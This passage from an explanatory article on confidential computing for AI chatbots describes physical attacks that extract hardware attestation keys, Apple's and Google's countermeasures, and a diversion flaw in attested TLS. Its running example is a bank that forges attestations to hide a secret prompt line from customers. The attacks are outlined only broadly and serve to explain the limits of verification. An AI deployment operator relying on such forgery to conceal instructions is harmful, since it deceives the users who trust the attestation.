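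Two research projects from autumn 2025 showed how little equipment a physical attack requires. In Battering RAM, academics in Belgium and Britain placed a small circuit board, made from about $50 of parts, between a server's processor and its memory. The board defeated the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, and on AMD's system it let them alter a protected machine while its attestation still looked correct. In TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000, and extracted the secret keys that Intel hardware uses to sign attestations. They also showed that such keys undermine Nvidia's confidential mode for GPUs, which relies on a trustworthy processor beside the GPU.

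Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider and worries about hackers, but it is a serious problem if the party under suspicion owns the machine.

If the mortgage bank extracted the signing key from one of its own servers, it could run the chatbot on an ordinary machine, with the hidden line in the prompt, and sign a statement that software 4f0a is running with prompt 6c1d. The customer's app would accept every signature. Hashing the prompt in each reply wouldn't help, because the bank could sign any hash. The forgery would work until the chip maker learned of the theft and revoked the key.

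Cohere lists attacks that require deep physical access among the risks its service doesn't eliminate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the cloud company responsible for keeping the hardware's root key from leaking. This helps only if the cloud company isn't the suspected operator.

Apple's design assumes an attacker with physical access to the machines. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each node's components at the factory, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival. An outside observer monitors the process, and devices refuse to send data to nodes that lack a certificate from this process. These steps protect better against a thief or a rogue employee than against Apple itself, because Apple organises most of them.

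Apple also tries to prevent anyone from directing a particular person's requests to a compromised node. An outside company hides the device's network address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user. This privacy protection also makes it harder for an operator to reserve a hidden prompt for one wealthy borrower, because the operator can't tell who is asking. The prompt could still respond to something in the borrower's question, since the node has to read that.

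The June 2026 expansion divides control of the system between Apple and Google. Apple now runs some requests in Google's data centres, on servers that combine Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to Google Cloud. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, while Google holds the machines. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent hardware makers, so one extracted key should not be enough to fake that evidence. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

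The bank could adopt a simpler version of this arrangement by renting its servers from a cloud company, so that any physical attack would require help from that company's staff. But the customer's app would need to verify that it was connected to one of those servers and not to a similar machine in the bank's basement.

### An attestation for the wrong machine

An attestation identifies the software on a machine but not where the machine is. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised research on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers found that an attacker could silently divert a connection, so that the client verifies a genuine server but sends its encrypted data to a compromised one.

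Tying the attestation to the connection is supposed to prevent this diversion, but none of the seven methods the researchers tested did so. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. One of the flaws received a severity rating of "high". A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, is adding formal verification (mathematical checks of a protocol's design) to its work on attestation.

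A better protocol could close this gap, but the customer would still have to trust the hardware's maker and still wouldn't know who has physical access to the server. The app would also need a list of approved machines from somebody other than the bank, so that it could refuse any machine not on the list. The cloud company could supply this list, much as Apple's ledger records the servers in Google's data centres.
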